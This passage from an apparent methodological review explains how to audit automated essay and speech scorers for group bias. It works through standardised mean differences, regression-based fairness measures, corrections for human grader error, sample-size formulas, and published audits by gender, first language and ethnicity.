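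The result shows that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough to make it do so, but not how large the penalty would be for real students. The researchers wrote all the essays themselves, and the originals were good answers, with human scores of 7 to 10, so the effect on weaker essays is unknown. Both models are also well behind the best now available. If a test's rubric includes formal style, some penalty would be appropriate, though perhaps not two points.

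Effect sizes from the two 2026 studies are not comparable, although both studies report Cohen's d. Jadhav and colleagues divided the average score change by the spread of the changes, which gave 4.25 for Llama's penalty for informal wording. Walsh and Ivan appear, from their figures, to have divided by the spread of the scores, which usually gives a much smaller number. Changes in points are easier to compare, as long as the auditor also states the scale.

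### Interpreting a change in score

A matched pair shows that a change in the text caused a change in the score, but not that the score should have stayed the same. Padding can make an essay worse by making its argument harder to find. In Walsh and Ivan's test, repetition lowered scores by 0.29 points. That may be a fair penalty, or it may be too large for students who pasted their answer twice by accident.

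Human graders can help to decide whether a change in the machine's score is a fault. The auditor gives the original responses to some graders and the altered versions to others, so that nobody sees both versions of the same response, and compares the average change in the human scores with the change in the machine's. If padding lowers both scores by 0.3 points, the machine is copying a human judgement. If it lowers the human score but raises the machine's by the same amount, the machine is rewarding something that human graders dislike. The test's makers still have to decide whether the human graders are right.

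Altered text can also be unnatural in ways that affect the score. Walsh and Ivan used random characters as spelling errors, unlike the mistakes people make, and describe their results as a worst case. A scorer might mark down a repeated essay because the repetition is unnatural, but still reward a student who makes the same point in three different ways. Researchers can get more natural pairs by asking writers to lengthen their own essays without adding ideas, or by cutting the repetition from long essays.

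Passing one test is weak evidence that a scorer will pass another. Walsh and Ivan tried one stock sentence on one scorer. In a 2014 study described by Cahill and colleagues, Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman altered short answers by making them longer, reusing words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary, then scored the results with three leading open-source programs. Some simple tricks had large effects, but the programs differed greatly in which tricks worked on them, and nobody could have predicted the differences from the programs' designs alone. An auditor therefore has to test the actual scorer, preferably with tricks students already use, such as templates from test-preparation courses and padding that experienced graders have noticed.

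## Comparing score differences between groups

An auditor can pad an essay and score it again but can't change the writer's gender or first language, so group audits have to compare different people. The groups may differ in skill, and the machine may also score equally skilled writers from each group differently. Auditors usually separate the two by using human scores as the measure of skill and checking whether the machine scores a group higher or lower than the human graders did.

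That question is narrower than whether the test is fair. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) notes that test fairness concerns whether scores mean the same thing for every group.

### The standard check

Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed the usual group checks in 2012. They suggested comparing average human and machine scores in each group, and also checking whether agreement, reliability and the prediction of outside results vary by group. Only the comparison of averages came with a numerical limit, and it is the check that Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, say they see most often. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, calculated it this way:

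1. Standardise the human scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. Standardise the machine scores in the same way, using their own average and standard deviation.
3. Subtract each response's standardised human score from its standardised machine score.
4. Average the results within each group, and look more closely at any group above 0.10 or below −0.10.

The averages and standard deviations in the first two steps must come from the whole sample. If the auditor standardised each group separately, every group's difference would be zero.

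Suppose human scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and machine scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. One group averages 3.40 from the humans and 3.41 from the machine. These raw averages are almost identical, but the standardised averages are 0.50 and 0.35, a difference of −0.15, so the group needs a closer look.

Another version of the check, also called the standardised mean difference (SMD), subtracts the raw averages and divides by the group's standard deviation. For this group it would give about 0.01. Johnson and McCaffrey recommend standardising both sets of scores when they are on different scales. When machine scores will replace human ones directly, test-takers will experience the raw difference. Auditors should report which version they used.

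### Three measures of group difference

Loukina and colleagues, who worked at ETS, argued that the SMD mixes up different kinds of unfairness. They proposed three measures, each based on a regression. The error in the table is the machine score minus the human score:

| Measure | Question | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | Are errors equally large in every group? | Predict the squared error from the group |
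| Overall score difference | Does the machine score some groups higher or lower than humans did? | Predict the error from the group |
| Conditional score difference | Do people with the same human score get different machine scores depending on their group? | Predict the error from the human score, then add the group |

Each measure gives the share of the variance in errors that group membership explains. For the conditional difference, this is the extra share that group membership explains after accounting for the human score. Zero means no difference between groups. RSMTool includes code for all three measures, and *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) later applied them to essays.

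A difference between groups can matter even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance in scoring errors. If two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points in their average error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, group membership explains only 4% of the variance. The share also doesn't show which group gains, so the auditor should report each group's difference in points as well.

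Accuracy must be measured separately from average differences, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test question on which average human and machine scores were almost identical (a standardized mean difference of 0.01). Yet the machine scores predicted true scores with only 25% less squared error than guessing the average every time.

### A simulated scorer that ignored first language

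Loukina and colleagues tested the measures on a spoken English exam in which each person answered six questions. They chose 742 speakers of each of six first languages, so that no language dominated the training data. Human graders had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers built four artificial scorers on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the other 6,768 responses:

- The random scorer used random numbers unrelated to the response.
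- The close copy used the human score plus a little random noise, and correlated with the human scores at 0.97.
- The noisy copy used the human score plus more noise, and correlated at 0.83.
- The country-only scorer used the speaker's native country and the country where the test took place, and correlated at 0.44.

Only the country-only scorer had any information about where a speaker came from. The SMDs were:

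| First language | Average human score | Random | Close copy | Noisy copy | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | +0.93 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Korean | 2.63 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.40 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | +0.63 | +0.02 | +0.11 | −0.70 |

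The noisy copy breached the 0.10 limit for German and Japanese speakers, although it could not have treated any language differently. The cause was the mix of scores in each group. The noisy copy's errors, in standard deviations, depended on the human score:

| Human score | Average error | Share of German speakers' responses | Share of Japanese speakers' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
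| 2 | +0.17 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 4 | −0.29 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each error by the group's share at that score, and adding up, nearly reproduces the SMDs:

German: 0.00 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.17 − 0.54 × 0.05 − 0.41 × 0.29 ≈ −0.14

Japanese: 0.11 × 0.35 + 0.52 × 0.17 − 0.34 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10

The small discrepancies from −0.13 and 0.11 are consistent with rounding and with errors that varied slightly between groups.

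### Why high-scoring groups lose points

The errors run from positive to negative because of regression to the mean. When two sets of scores correlate at r, someone who is one standard deviation above average on one set is, on average, only r standard deviations above average on the other. A group's expected SMD from a scorer like the noisy copy is therefore:

expected SMD = (r − 1) × group's distance from the average human score, in standard deviations

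German speakers were about 0.79 standard deviations above average, and Japanese speakers were about 0.62 below. With r at 0.83, the formula gives expected SMDs of −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers. It also works for the random scorer, where r is zero and the expected SMDs are −0.79 and +0.62.

By this formula, a scorer with a correlation of 0.70 would exceed the limit for any group more than a third of a standard deviation from the average. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) gives the same explanation for a neural essay scorer that raised the scores of lower-scoring groups towards the overall average.

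Loukina and colleagues calculate that the noisy copy would lower German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16, a real loss for the people affected. But they warn against looking for the cause in how it handles German speakers' English, because it does nothing peculiar there. The developers would need to make the scorer more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale.

Matching people on their human scores removes this effect. The noisy copy lowers a human score of 4 by about 0.29 standard deviations whoever the speaker is, so German and Japanese speakers with a 4 lose equally. In a check using 450 responses from each language, drawn to have the same mix of human scores, the SMDs of the three scorers that were not given the speaker's origin all fell below 0.02 in size, while those of the country-only scorer stayed high. The conditional score difference makes the same comparison by regression,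 without discarding more than half of the responses as this matching did.

In the full test set, first language explained these shares of the variance in errors. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant:

| Scorer | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0% | 18.9% | – |
| Close copy | – | 1.2% | – |
| Noisy copy | 0.3% | 5.8% | – |
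| Country only | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The country-only scorer did best on the overall difference and worst on the conditional one because it gave almost every German speaker a score near the German average. The group's average score was therefore right, but its weakest speakers scored too high and its strongest too low.

Its SMDs were still the largest, because its scores varied so little that dividing by their standard deviation magnified the gaps between groups. An auditor who looked only at raw average differences would have approved the one scorer that based its scores on where people came from.

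### Results for a real speech scorer

Loukina and colleagues then applied the measures to a working speech scorer, a regression on 77 features of delivery, grammar and vocabulary. They compared it with separate models trained for each first language, and with a model that used only 34 of the features. The smaller model excluded any feature for which first language explained more than 3% of the variance among responses with the same human score.

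| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | – | 13.5% |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Separate models removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional one, because two people who spoke equally well could now get different scores for having different first languages. Dropping features had the opposite effect. Loukina and colleagues weigh the measures differently depending on how the scorer is used. They say equal accuracy might matter most if countries use a scorer independently and never compare results, but a large conditional difference would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

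With all 77 features, only Japanese speakers fell outside the ±0.10 limit, with an SMD of −0.26. German speakers were within it at +0.08, but the other measures gave conflicting results for them. Compared with Spanish speakers, their machine scores were 0.11 points lower relative to human scores overall, but 0.16 points higher among people with the same human score. Loukina and colleagues conclude that the scorer may have favoured German speakers while their high proficiency hid the advantage in the overall figures.

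### Allowing for error in human scores

That conclusion treats a human score as an exact measure of proficiency. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that real human scores contain error, and in their data two graders' scores correlated at only 0.66. Johnson and McCaffrey warn that matching people on such scores can make a fair scorer look unfair.

A German speaker and a Japanese speaker may each receive a 3 from the graders, but some 3s should have been 2s or 4s. Many more German speakers deserve a 4 than a 2, so a German speaker with a 3 is more likely to have been underrated than overrated. The reverse is true of the Japanese speaker. A scorer that measured their English correctly would, on average, score the German speaker higher, and this would appear as favouritism in the conditional difference. The simulation couldn't reveal the problem, because its copies included the graders' errors.

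The fairer comparison is between people with the same true score rather than the same grade from one grader. Nobody observes true scores, but a method called errors-in-variables regression can estimate the comparison if some responses have two human scores. For two groups, it works like this:

slope = covariance of human and machine scores ÷ (variance of human scores − error variance)

group difference = gap in average machine scores − slope × gap in average human scores

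The covariance and variances describe differences between people within a group. The error variance is half the average squared difference between two graders' scores for the same response.

For example, suppose group A averages 3.20 from humans and 3.08 from the machine, while group B averages 2.60 from both. The groups then differ by 0.60 points on the human scores and 0.48 on the machine scores. The human scores have a variance of 0.50, of which 0.20 is error, and their covariance with the machine scores is 0.24. Without the correction, the slope is 0.24 ÷ 0.50 = 0.48, and group A appears to have an advantage of 0.48 − (0.48 × 0.60), or 0.19 points. With the correction, the slope is 0.24 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.80, and the advantage is 0.48 − (0.80 × 0.60), or zero.

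The published figures allow a rough version of this correction for the speech scorer. They imply that, within a language group, machine scores rose by about 0.40 points for each point of human score. If graders' errors were equally large for every language, about 42% of the variance in human scores within a group was error. The slope on the true score is then 0.40 ÷ 0.58, or 0.69. The correction subtracts the extra 0.29, multiplied by the gap in human averages, from each published difference:

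| Compared with Spanish speakers | Gap in human averages | Difference at the same human score | Estimated difference at the same true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.33 | −0.15 |

Error in the human scores could therefore explain most of the German speakers' apparent advantage and most of the Korean and Chinese speakers' disadvantage. It would explain only about half of the Japanese speakers' disadvantage, so that is the result to investigate. Because of the same error, even a feature that measures proficiency well will differ between groups at the same human score, so the 3% rule may have removed some of the best features from the version with 34 features.

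Johnson and McCaffrey also show that a scorer can be fair at every true score and still fail the standard check. Their derivation leads to a more general version of the earlier formula:

expected SMD = [r(human, machine) ÷ r(human, human) − 1] × group's distance from the average human score

The machine gives high-scoring groups lower scores than graders do if it agrees with graders less well than they agree with each other, and slightly higher scores if it agrees better. The speech scorer's correlation with graders was 0.71, compared with 0.66 between graders, so a fair scorer would have produced an SMD of about +0.06 for German speakers and −0.05 for Japanese speakers. The actual figures were +0.08 and −0.26, so the larger discrepancy was again for the Japanese speakers.

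Johnson and McCaffrey also test for the same kind of unfairness with a structural equation model, which estimates the true scores and their relation to the machine scores at the same time. In *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) combine each response's human and machine scores into a single number that holds all the information the two scores give about the true score. They then compare groups using that number instead of the human score.

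Johnson and McCaffrey tried errors-in-variables regression and the structural equation model on three reading questions. Each question had more than 16,000 student answers, about 5% of which had a second human score. A simple automated scorer graded the answers based on which pairs of letters occurred in them. The structural equation model detected unfairness on all three questions, and the regression detected it on two. The structural equation model may be more sensitive, but it assumes that scores follow a roughly normal distribution.

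With so many answers, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The largest gap between any two ethnic groups was about 0.05 points on each of the first two questions and 0.22 on the third, which had a four-point scale. Part of the gap on the third question came from letter pairs in words that some students copied from the question. Another 0.07 points came from one group's answers containing more distinct letter pairs (127 on average, against 82). Longer answers usually contain more distinct pairs, so length may have contributed.

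None of these methods can detect a bias that most graders share, such as unfairly marking down an accent. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests a check called differential item functioning, which tests whether equally able people from different groups score differently on a question. Running this check on the human scores and then on the machine scores would help show whether a difference began with the graders. The check needs another measure of ability, such as results on the rest of the test.

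### How many responses each group needs

The variance of the difference between two standardised scores that correlate at r is 2(1 − r). To detect an SMD of a given size, a group therefore needs this many responses:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) ÷ SMD²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With r at 0.70 and an SMD of 0.10, n = 7.84 × 0.6 ÷ 0.01, or about 470. Other cases, rounded to the nearest ten, are:

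| Correlation of human and machine scores | SMD of 0.05 | SMD of 0.10 | SMD of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2,510 | 630 | 160 |
| 0.70 | 1,880 | 470 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 1,250 | 310 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 630 | 160 | 40 |

The formula assumes that:

- both sets of standardised scores have a standard deviation of about 1 within the group, and correlate there as they do overall
- the whole sample is large enough to fix the overall averages and standard deviations
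- the responses are independent of one another
- the auditor tests one group's SMD against zero

If the auditor compares two groups with each other instead, each needs twice as many responses, or about 940. If the auditor tests six groups and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each group needs about 730 responses rather than 470.

The errors in one person's answers may also be correlated. If each person gives six answers whose errors correlate at 0.1, the group needs 1.5 times as many responses, or about 710. Loukina and colleagues found no such correlation in their data, which had 1,128 test responses from 188 people for each language.

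Small groups often breach the 0.10 limit by chance. With 100 responses and r at 0.70, a group with no real difference would breach it about 20% of the time. A result inside the limit doesn't prove fairness, so the auditor should report a confidence interval. An auditor needs about 510 responses to have an 80% chance of showing that a group with no real difference lies within 0.10 of zero.

Small scoring biases take large samples to detect. When Kucia and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B's overall bias, an average error of −0.05 points, they needed 515 essays from one part of ASAP 2.0 and 1,460 from the other before the 95% interval excluded zero. A group audit would need samples of roughly that size from every group to detect a bias that small.

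Many groups are too small for this comparison, and *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* notes that they may go unassessed as a result. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a method for small samples. Empirical Bayes methods typically use results from all groups to stabilize each group's estimate, pulling the least certain estimates furthest towards the average.

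Suppose real SMDs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a group of 60 people has an observed SMD of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. The adjusted estimate is:

0.20 × 0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.04

The adjustment prevents many false alarms, but it can hide a real problem if the scorer treats one small group very differently from the rest. An auditor should therefore report the unadjusted figure too and collect more responses from any small group with a large observed difference.

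## What audits by gender, first language and ethnicity have found

Audits of automated essay scorers have mostly found small gaps between machine and human scores by gender, and larger gaps by first language. Errors in the human grades or real differences in skill can produce part of either gap, so most published figures need some adjustment before they count as evidence of bias.

### Early audits of e-rater

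Chodorow and Burstein examined whether essay length could explain score differences among TOEFL essays by native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. With length held fixed, scores from human readers and the 2001 version of e-rater still showed the same pattern, so something else, perhaps grammar or vocabulary, also separated the groups. The shared pattern is mildly reassuring about e-rater, but it doesn't mean the gaps were the same size in machine and human scores.

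In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) looked for differences between human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country. On an earlier version of the GRE, e-rater's average scores differed notably from the human averages for some demographic groups. ETS used e-rater only to check the human score and limited how far the two could disagree, so these differences did not harm anyone's reported score. They would have affected reported scores on a test that used e-rater's scores directly.

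### Gender and ethnicity in American school essays

PERSUADE is a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. It includes the gender, ethnicity and English-learner status of many of the writers, so it is often used for group audits.

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained the neural network XLNet on part of the collection and tested it on 10,356 other essays. They weighted the essays so that the groups in each comparison had the same mix of human scores. After weighting, XLNet's scores averaged 0.06 standard deviations higher for girls than for boys, and 0.07 lower for Black students than for White students. No other overall gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The unweighted human scores differed in the same directions, so Kwako and Ormerod concluded that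 XLNet slightly magnified those differences.

A fair scorer could produce much of this pattern. As with the German and Japanese speakers in the previous section, matching students on imperfect human grades makes a scorer appear to favour the higher-scoring group. Two graders of these essays agreed at a QWK of 0.745. If the final grade averaged their judgements, its reliability would be 2 × 0.745 ÷ 1.745, or about 0.854. A scorer that measured skill correctly would then show an apparent advantage of 14.6% of the gap in human averages. The last column below applies that figure, assuming that the grades have a standard deviation of about 1 point:

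| Comparison | Gap in human averages (points) | Gap in average length (words) | XLNet gap at the same human score (SD) | Gap expected from grader error (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +28 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −34 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic and White students | −0.34 | −29 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | +77 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
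| English learners and others | −0.66 | −47 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Low-income students and others | −0.67 | −79 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Grader error could account for about half of the gender gap, more than half of the gap between Black and White students, and all of the gaps for English learners and low-income students. For Asian students, who wrote the longest essays, it would produce a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed.

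*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays, giving it the rubric and three graded examples. Gender explained less than 1% of the variance in GPT-4o's scoring errors on every measure, and the effect was usually not statistically significant.

In separate sessions, they also asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It answered "uncertain" about gender for roughly nine essays in ten, but it almost always guessed the language background and was right 82% of the time. Always guessing "native" would have done better, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that rule on only one of the six essay questions, which was about distance learning and was answered by two-thirds of the non-native writers.

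Language background mattered more when GPT-4o had predicted it correctly. Among those essays, it explained 9.3% of the variance in scoring errors after controlling for the human score, and the average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers. Among the other essays, the effect was not significant. The paper doesn't report whether the errors raised or lowered non-native writers' scores.

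GPT-4o may have scored the non-native essays it recognised worse because of their weaker English, rather than because it recognised the writers as non-native. It probably recognised the non-native essays with the most obvious language errors and the native essays that were most fluent. Comparing these two sets would exaggerate any difference in how the model scores weak and strong English, whether or not the writer's identity affected the score. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare recognised and unrecognised non-native writers whose essays contain similar errors.

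Describing the writer in the prompt can also change a score, as in the earlier experiment with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples alongside descriptions of different eighth-grade students. The scores varied with the described student's race, social class and type of school. The model is old, and this effect cannot occur when a scorer receives only the essay.

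### European and East Asian writers in the TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest of these recent audits by first language. Gayed trained Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight LLM, on 480 graded essays and then had it score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version of the collection gives only a human band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma scored in half-point steps, and its scores fell within the human band for 78% of the essays.

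Writers from European-language backgrounds (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than those from East Asian ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean) in every band. The gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium and 0.30 among high. The 11 languages also ranked in much the same order in all three bands, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96.

The regional groups were not entirely uniform. German writers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band and French writers 0.32 above, but Italian writers were almost exactly average. Hindi speakers, who were in neither group, scored 0.29 above average. Korean and Japanese writers both scored 0.34 below.

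The number of training essays from each language group doesn't explain the order. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers slightly high. Chinese speakers had written the most (83), and Gemma also scored them low for their band.

Gayed points out that the bands may be too broad to hold skill constant. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and 61% of German writers reached it, compared with 17% of Japanese writers. A German writer in the high band is therefore more likely to be near the top of it than a Japanese writer. He says settling the question would take the original ETS scores, which are not public, or a second human grading of some of the essays.

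Meanwhile, the band shares allow a rough estimate. Suppose that human scores in each region follow a bell curve, and choose the curve that puts the right share of essays in each band. The averages come out at about 3.59 for the European group and 3.10 for the East Asian group, and the curves also give each group's average within each band. Grader error adds to the gap, as before. On the German and Swiss TOEFL essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues studied, two ETS graders agreed at a QWK of 0.67, which implies a reliability of about 0.80 for the average of two grades. With that figure, a fair scorer would show these gaps:

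| Band | Actual gap | Expected from broad bands | Expected from broad bands and grader error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

By this estimate, real differences in skill could account for about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and three-quarters of it in the high band, leaving 0.07 to 0.16 points unexplained. Grader error could explain the whole gap in the medium band only if the human grades had a reliability of about 0.40, which is implausibly low for the average of two trained graders. Gemma also bunched its scores towards the middle, which would make the expected gaps smaller and the unexplained part larger. So there are probably real differences in skill within the bands, but Gemma also seems to have weighed something in the writing differently from the ETS graders.

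The same tendency makes Gemma look accurate for a group in one band and inaccurate in another. In the low band, it agreed with the human band for 66% of essays by speakers of East Asian languages and 48% of those by speakers of European languages, and it moved nearly all of the rest up to medium. In the high band, it agreed for 86% of essays by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers. These differences barely show in overall agreement, which was between 76% and 80% for every language.

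The German result has some support from tests of another model. In a 2025 study that Gayed describes, Liu, Qi and Lu tested a trained version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model scored all four groups higher than the human graders did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. But both studies used essays from the same collection, so the pattern could be specific to those essays or their graders.

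### A French exam and an English speaking test

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* applied the three measures proposed by Loukina and colleagues to eight scorers and 27,683 essays from a French exam. It found no bias by gender or by the language that candidates mainly used in daily life, except that some scorers showed a language bias on the 791 essays where two human graders had disagreed by two levels. On those essays, language explained up to 20% of the variance in squared errors and up to 11% of the variance in errors among essays with the same human score.

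Those shares are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. The researchers tested each scorer in ten rounds, which would leave about 79 of these essays in each round. If they used the eight language categories from their sampling plan, language would appear to explain about 9% of the variance by chance alone (7 ÷ 78). No bias appeared in a separate set of 961 essays, each graded by at least nine people. That would be expected if unreliable human grades had caused the earlier result, though the smaller set could also have missed a modest bias.

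The evidence for speech is more limited. Uehara checked how well his timing measures predicted fluency grades within each language group. The correlation ranged from 0.40 for Taiwanese speakers to 0.94 for Thai speakers, but each of the six groups had only 18 to 20 people, and the Taiwanese interval ran from −0.16 to 0.85. He rightly draws no conclusion about fairness. Even with a much larger sample, these correlations would not show whether a scorer took a point off every Taiwanese speaker.

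### How length can carry a group difference

A scorer that isn't given the writer's gender can still favour girls if it rewards length and girls write more. In the German and Swiss essays, which averaged 311 words, being a girl correlated with length at 0.11, or about 18 extra words.

The human scores in the same study show the effect. Among students with the same measured proficiency and background, girls scored about 0.10 points higher than boys on the scale of 0 to 5. When Fleckenstein and colleagues also held length fixed, the gap fell to about 0.03 points and was no longer statistically significant. The fall is close to what length would predict, since 82 words went with 0.3 points and 18 words would therefore go with about 0.07. (The word and point figures for gender are conversions from the published coefficients.)

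Whether an auditor should hold length fixed depends on the question. Suppose the auditor suspects that a scorer marks down grammatical habits common among Japanese speakers, whose essays are also shorter. Comparing essays of equal length keeps the auditor from mistaking a penalty on short essays for one on grammar. Length is a confound here, and Chodorow and Burstein had a good reason to control for it.

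Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a scorer favors girls. Boys and girls deserve the same average grade, 3.0, but girls write 30 more words of restatement, and the scorer adds 0.3 points per 100 words regardless of content. Girls will then average 0.09 points more than boys. If the auditor controls for length, the audit will show no gap, even though girls' reported scores are still higher on average because of the extra words.

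If the 30 words had added good reasons instead, human graders would have raised the girls' grades too. The scorer's 0.09 points might then be deserved, and the comparison with human scores would show no gap.

Comparing essays of the same length can also create a gap between groups. If one group writes more at every level of skill, its 300-word essays will usually come from weaker writers than the other group's. A fair scorer would give those essays lower scores, which would look like bias against the group that writes more.

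An auditor should therefore compare the groups with and without controlling for length, correcting for grader error both times, and report both results. The comparison without the control shows how much a group gains or loses relative to human graders. The difference between the two results estimates how much of that gain or loss is associated with length. Whether that part is a fault depends on the decision about which kinds of length deserve credit.

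A length explanation can be checked against the PERSUADE figures. Suppose XLNet gave 0.1 unearned points per 100 words, on top of the gaps expected from grader error. Girls would then lead boys by 0.06 standard deviations, Asian students would lead White students by 0.07, and Black students would trail White students by 0.08. The actual figures were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.07. But low-income students would trail others by 0.18, and the actual gap was 0.10, so length can't be the whole explanation. Kwako and Ormerod did not repeat their comparison with length held fixed, which would have tested the explanation directly.

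Guesses of an individual's gender based on length were barely better than chance, with an agreement of 0.058 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A feature can therefore be too weak to predict an individual's gender and still shift a group's average.

### Whether a scorer uses what it represents

Kwako and Ormerod also tried to predict students' groups from the internal numbers that XLNet used for scoring. Agreement between predicted and actual groups was no higher than 0.28 for gender on any question, but it reached 0.75 for English-learner status on the question about distance learning. They could not tell whether XLNet used this information to calculate scores. A network can represent an attribute without the score depending on it.

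Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, tested the two things separately. The method works as follows for gender:

1. Run each speaker's answers through the scorer and record the numbers at one layer of the network. Each speaker becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate women's points from men's with a flat boundary. If it does much better than 50%, the layer represents gender.
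3. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the women's side.
4. For each speaker, calculate the direction in which the numbers would have to move to raise the score fastest.
5. Subtract the cosine of the angle between the two directions from 1, and average over the speakers.

A result of 1 means the directions are at right angles, so a small move towards "female" leaves the score unchanged. The move raises the score if the result is below 1 and lowers it if the result is above 1.

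They applied this to two scorers, using 1,657 people who had taken a business English speaking test. One scorer used BERT, a text network, and read only a transcript. The other used Whisper, a speech network, and had both the sound and the transcript. Results for BERT's last hidden layer and for the input to Whisper's scoring layers were:

| Attribute | BERT: accuracy | BERT: influence | Whisper: accuracy | Whisper: influence |
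|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic level (A2) or above | 87% | 0.46 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Female | 52% | 1.11 | 85% | 1.02 |
| Aged 30 or under | 54% | 1.06 | 75% | 1.01 |
| First language Dutch | 66% | 0.52 | 89% | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | 66% | 1.10 | 89% | 1.00 |

The first row is a check on the method, because proficiency ought to be represented and ought to raise the score. It did both.

Whisper represented gender, age and first language well, presumably because its input was audio, but moving its internal representations towards any of these attributes hardly changed the score. Gender's influence was 0.02 from neutral, compared with 0.17 for proficiency at the same layer. The researchers' main conclusion is therefore that finding an attribute inside a scorer is not in itself evidence of bias.

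BERT's figure of 0.52 for Dutch, an effect almost as large as that of proficiency, probably reflects Dutch speakers' proficiency as well as any favouritism. Human examiners had given them an average of 0.82 points more than everyone else, on a scale of 0 to 6. A classifier trained to pick out Dutch speakers will therefore partly learn to pick out good speakers, and moving in that direction should raise the score. Gujarati speakers averaged 0.45 points less than everyone else, and their figure was above 1. A cleaner test would train the classifier on Dutch speakers and others with the same human scores.

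Women and men had the same average human score, so proficiency can't explain BERT's influence figure of 1.11 for women, but chance easily could. The classifier was right only 52% of the time, so its direction had little to do with gender. BERT's layer also has just 20 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in 20 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.22 (1 ÷ √20). In Whisper's layer, which has 2,048 numbers, the typical difference is only 0.02. The two scorers' influence figures are not directly comparable, and Whisper's 0.96 for Dutch may be about as notable as BERT's 0.52.

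The accuracies may also be too high, because they were measured on the training data. A classifier with 2,048 inputs can find patterns in 1,657 people that would not hold for other people.

The result also depends on how the researchers find the direction. When Labroo and colleagues used a second method, meant to give cleaner directions, BERT's figure for Dutch moved from 0.52 to 0.92. They attribute the change to a weakness of the second method. Among the first languages, they report influence only for Dutch and Gujarati, because the classifiers for the other six failed in at least one of BERT's layers. The test therefore gives no result for Japanese speakers, whose low scores from the speech scorer in the previous section were the hardest to explain.

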